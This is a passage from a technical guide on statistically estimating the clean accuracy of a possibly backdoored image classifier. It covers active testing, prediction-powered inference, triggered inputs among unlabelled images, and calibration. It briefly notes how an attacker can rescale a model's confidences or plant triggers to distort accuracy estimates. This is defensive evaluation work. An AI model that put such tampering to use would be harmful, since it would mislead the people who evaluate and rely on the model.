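*v*<sub>j</sub> = 1 + (*N* − *n*) / (*N* − *j*) × (1 / ((*N* − *j* + 1) × *q*<sub>j</sub>) − 1)

where *q*<sub>j</sub> is the probability of drawing it from the images still left. If all the remaining images are equally likely, every weight is 1 and the estimate is the ordinary score.

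Accuracy is best estimated by drawing each image with probability proportional to the chance that the model misclassifies it. Nobody knows these chances, so Kossen and colleagues estimate them with a surrogate, another model that predicts the true labels. With groups of separately trained networks as surrogates, active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random drawing on CIFAR-10 and about half as many on CIFAR-100. The reduction was similar for estimates of accuracy and of the model's loss (a measure of error that also takes confidence into account).

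The choice of surrogate matters a lot on a suspect model. The easiest option is to use the tested model itself and draw the images where its confidence is lowest. When Kossen and colleagues tried this on a standard image classifier trained on only 250 pictures of clothing, it did worse than random drawing. A random forest, a much simpler model, worked best, apparently because it made different mistakes. They recommend against relying on the tested model alone unless there is good reason to trust its confidence, which a defender doesn't have with a possibly backdoored model. Networks that the defender trains on the same poisoned data would also be poor surrogates, since they would tend to make the same mistakes.

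A bad surrogate doesn't bias the estimate as long as every image has some chance of being selected. Kossen and colleagues therefore set a minimum probability for each image, which also stops the weights from becoming extreme.

Later results on language models are mixed. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) used a fixed surrogate that had seen only a few labelled examples in its prompt, and the typical estimation error was 32% lower than with random drawing. But Liu and colleagues found that adapted versions of the method didn't beat random drawing when models wrote longer answers, because the weights magnified the surrogate's mistakes. They therefore used strata instead.

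Wrong labels can also make active testing fail, as Berrada and colleagues found in one case on a collection of film reviews. Of the 136 examples with the highest loss, 67% had wrong labels, and removing all 136 solved the problem. When the surrogate and the tested model are both confident in the true answer, an example with a wrong label is unlikely to be drawn but gets a large weight if it is. A poisoned image with a false label could have the same effect, so the defender should recheck the label of any image with a large weight.

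If the 500 images already have labels and there are no others, active testing doesn't help, and the defender should test the model on all of them.

### Prediction-powered inference

A defender with 500 labelled images and many unlabelled ones can use the unlabelled images to find out whether the 500 are unusually easy. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a general method for combining a few trusted labels with many predictions. For accuracy, the defender needs a proxy, a score that is available for every image and tends to be high when the suspect model is right. A simple proxy is 1 if a second model gives the same answer as the suspect model and 0 if it doesn't. The estimate is

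estimate = *m* + λ × (average proxy on unlabelled images − average proxy on labelled images)

where *m* is the measured clean accuracy and λ is the weight given to the proxy. The original method uses λ = 1, and later versions choose λ to make the variance as small as possible.

Suppose the two models' answers on the defender's 500 images are as follows:

| | Suspect model right | Suspect model wrong |
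|---|---|---|
| Models agree | 451 | 7 |
| Models disagree | 20 | 22 |

The models agree on 91.6% of these images but on only 90.0% of 50,000 unlabelled images from the same source, so the labelled set is probably a little easier than average. With the best weight, about 0.50 here, the estimate is 94.2 + 0.50 × (90.0 − 91.6) = 93.4%, and its 95% interval is 91.8% to 95.0%. The ordinary normal interval, 92.2% to 96.2%, is about a quarter wider.

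The gain depends on ρ, the correlation between the proxy and whether the suspect model is right. Write *C* for the covariance of the two and *V* for the variance of the proxy. With unlimited unlabelled images, the variance of the estimate is

(*p*(1 − *p*) − 2λ*C* + λ²*V*) / *n*

This is smallest when λ = *C* / *V*. Substituting that value gives

*p*(1 − *p*) × (1 − ρ²) / *n*

The correlation in the example is 0.6, so the proxy reduces the variance to 0.64 times its original value, and 500 labels give the same precision as about 780 (500 / 0.64) without the proxy. For a model with 93% accuracy, the standard error falls from 1.14 to 0.91 points. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) also gives the variance for a limited number *U* of unlabelled images, where ρ² becomes ρ² × *U* / (*n* + *U*).

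| Correlation | 500 labels act like, with unlimited unlabelled images | With 4,500 unlabelled images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 521 | 519 |
| 0.4 | 595 | 584 |
| 0.6 | 781 | 740 |
| 0.8 | 1,389 | 1,179 |
| 0.9 | 2,632 | 1,845 |

A correlation of 0.6 is hard to reach when the suspect model makes few errors. In the example, the second model disagreed with the suspect model on 22 of its 29 errors and only 20 of its 471 correct answers, so it must be about as accurate as the suspect model. A defender who trusts such a model could use it instead, unless it is too slow or expensive. A weaker model that agrees with 84% of the suspect model's correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones gives a correlation of about 0.35, and 500 labels then give an estimate as precise as about 570 would without the second model. Arawjo's rule of thumb is that a proxy is worthwhile if ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to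 use if it is below 0.2. A correlation of 0.6 gives a ρ² of 0.36, slightly below the threshold for a worthwhile proxy.

The same method works for the accuracy drop after repair. The defender replaces "right or wrong" with the change in each image's result, and the proxy with the change in agreement. If these two changes had a correlation of 0.6, the paired standard error in the running case would fall from 1.02 to 0.82 points. But Chen and colleagues point out that a proxy can predict each result well and the change badly, or the reverse.

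### What a poor proxy costs

If the labelled and unlabelled images come from the same source, the proxy has the same average on both, apart from chance differences. The correction then averages zero, however bad the proxy is. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) states that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the proxy is biased.

A poor proxy can make the estimate noisier. Suppose the second model agrees with the suspect model on 80% of images, but agreement is unrelated to whether the suspect model is right. With λ = 1, the standard error for 500 labels rises from 1.14 to 2.12 percentage points. The best λ would be zero, but the defender has to estimate λ from the same 500 labels.

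Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculated in *No Free Lunch* how much error this estimation adds. For normally distributed data with *n* labels, the method is more accurate than using the labels alone only if the correlation is above 1 / √(*n* − 2). The threshold is about 0.04 with 500 labels and 0.24 with 20, so a defender with 500 labels risks little by using a weak proxy.

Using the same labels to choose λ and to compute the estimate also adds a small bias. The estimate in the example is too high by about 0.08 points on average with 500 labels and by 2.1 points with 20, according to Mani and colleagues' formula. The usual intervals are also too narrow. In a test on protein data with 20 labels, they contained the true value only 87% of the time, although the correlation was 0.81. The defender can remove the bias by choosing λ on one half of the labelled images, computing the estimate on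 the other half, then swapping the halves and averaging the two results. This raises the threshold for normal data to about 0.06 with 500 labels.

Everything so far assumes that the second model never trained on the 500 labelled images. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) gives a method for defenders who have no second model and must train one on those images. However, a model trained on a few hundred images is likely to be a weak proxy.

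### Triggered inputs among the unlabelled images

Unlabelled images are easiest to collect once the model is in use, but some of these may carry the trigger. If they do, the labelled and unlabelled images come from different distributions, and the correction doesn't average to zero.

Suppose 5% of the unlabelled images carry a trigger, and the second model, which has no backdoor, agrees with the suspect model on 2% of those and 90% of the rest. Agreement on the unlabelled images then falls to 85.6%. The estimate for the running-case model would average 90.8%, which is between its clean accuracy of 93% and its accuracy on the mixed inputs, about 88.5% if it gets 2% of triggered inputs right.

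More unlabelled images wouldn't reduce this error, because it is a bias. To estimate clean accuracy, the defender needs unlabelled images from a source that the attacker couldn't reach. The fall in agreement may still be a useful warning. Agreement drops from 91.6% on the labelled images to 85.6% on the others, a gap of nearly five standard errors, so the defender should look at the images on which the models disagree. An innocent change, such as worse lighting, could cause a similar gap. And if the second model has the same backdoor, perhaps because both came from the same repository, the two will agree on triggered inputs and there may be no gap.

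### Estimating accuracy without labels

A classifier usually gives each answer with a confidence, such as 95% for "speed-limit sign". Its confidences are calibrated if, at every level, they match how often it is right, so that it is right on 95% of the answers it gives with 95% confidence. A calibrated model's average confidence equals its accuracy, so the defender could estimate that accuracy by averaging the model's confidence over any number of unlabelled images.

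The defender has little reason to assume that a suspect model's average confidence matches its accuracy, because whoever controls the weights can change the confidences without changing any answers. For example, if a two-class model gives an answer with 93% confidence, multiplying the outputs of its last layer by three raises that confidence to 99.96% and leaves the answer the same. The clean accuracy is unchanged, but the average confidence now overstates it.

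Models without a backdoor can be badly overconfident too. On CIFAR-100, Kossen and colleagues found that the loss estimated from a classifier's confidence was orders of magnitude too low for some images. The classifier was confidently wrong on these images, and an estimate without labels counts such predictions as almost certainly correct.

Using another model's labels doesn't solve the problem. *Active Surrogate Estimators* (2022) proposes basing the estimate on a surrogate model's likely labels for the whole pool instead of real labels. Berrada and colleagues tested this method with fixed surrogates that need little compute. It did well for one model on a hate-speech dataset, but otherwise did much worse than active testing with real labels.

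Calibration is harder to rely on when the images come from a different source. Suppose the running-case model is calibrated on CIFAR-10, with 93% average confidence, and the defender wants to use it on the security camera, where its accuracy is 88%. The method works only if average confidence also falls to 88%. The defender can't tell from unlabelled images whether it has fallen far enough, because the same images and confidences could have different true labels. Recht and colleagues found that accuracy can fall this much even when the new images closely resemble the old ones.

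Triggered inputs are a more extreme change. Gu and colleagues' model was 95% confident in its wrong answer on the stop sign with the Post-it note. If it was as confident about other triggered signs, its average confidence would suggest about 95% accuracy on images it almost always gets wrong.

The defender can still use the confidences as the proxy in prediction-powered inference. The labelled images correct for any distortion, so an attacker who tampers with the confidences can make the estimate less precise but can't bias it, if both the labelled and unlabelled images are clean.

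The savings reported for stratified sampling and active testing come from ordinary models, and the tests of prediction-powered inference described here did not involve backdoored models either. The backdoor papers discussed earlier measure clean accuracy by simply counting correct answers on a test set. The proofs that the estimates are unbiased hold for any fixed model, including a backdoored one. But the savings depend on how well the defender can predict the model's mistakes, which has to be inferred for a backdoored model.

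### A worked report for 500 images

Suppose the defender in the running case draws 50 random images from each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes in the withheld pool. A useful report of the result would contain the following:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Right answers | 471 of 500 (94.2%) |
| 95% interval | 91.8% to 95.9% (Wilson) |
| How the set was drawn | 50 at random from each class of a private pool of 5,000; all classes equally common in the pool and in the intended use |
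| Label check | One person checked all 500 labels without seeing the model's answers |
| Other uses of the images | None: no training, repair or choice of settings |
| Access by the model's maker | None |
| Right answers by class, out of 50 | Aeroplane 48, car 50, bird 45, cat 42, deer 47, dog 44, frog 49, horse 48, ship 49, truck 49 |
| Inputs covered | Unaltered photographs like those in the pool; no known triggers |

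The count comes first because a reader can calculate any interval from it, while "94%" could come from 47 images out of 50 or 9,400 out of 10,000. The Wilson interval is slightly wider than necessary here because drawing equal numbers from each class slightly reduces the variance. Bowyer and colleagues give short Python code for the Wilson and Bayesian intervals, using SciPy.

The accuracy for each class is much less certain than the overall accuracy. The interval for cats is 71.5% to 91.7%, and for cars it is 92.9% to 100%, even though the model got every car right. The lowest class score is partly bad luck. If the model were 93% accurate on every class, at least one of the ten classes would have 42 or fewer correct answers about 20% of the time. A defender who cares about cats should test more of them before concluding that the model is bad at them.

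The entry for other uses can change the whole report. If the defender had fine-tuned the model on all 500 images, they should report that and give no interval. If they had used 250 for repair and kept 250 for evaluation, only the evaluation images would count. If the model classified 233 of those correctly, the defender would report an accuracy of 93.2%, with an interval of 89.4% to 95.7%.
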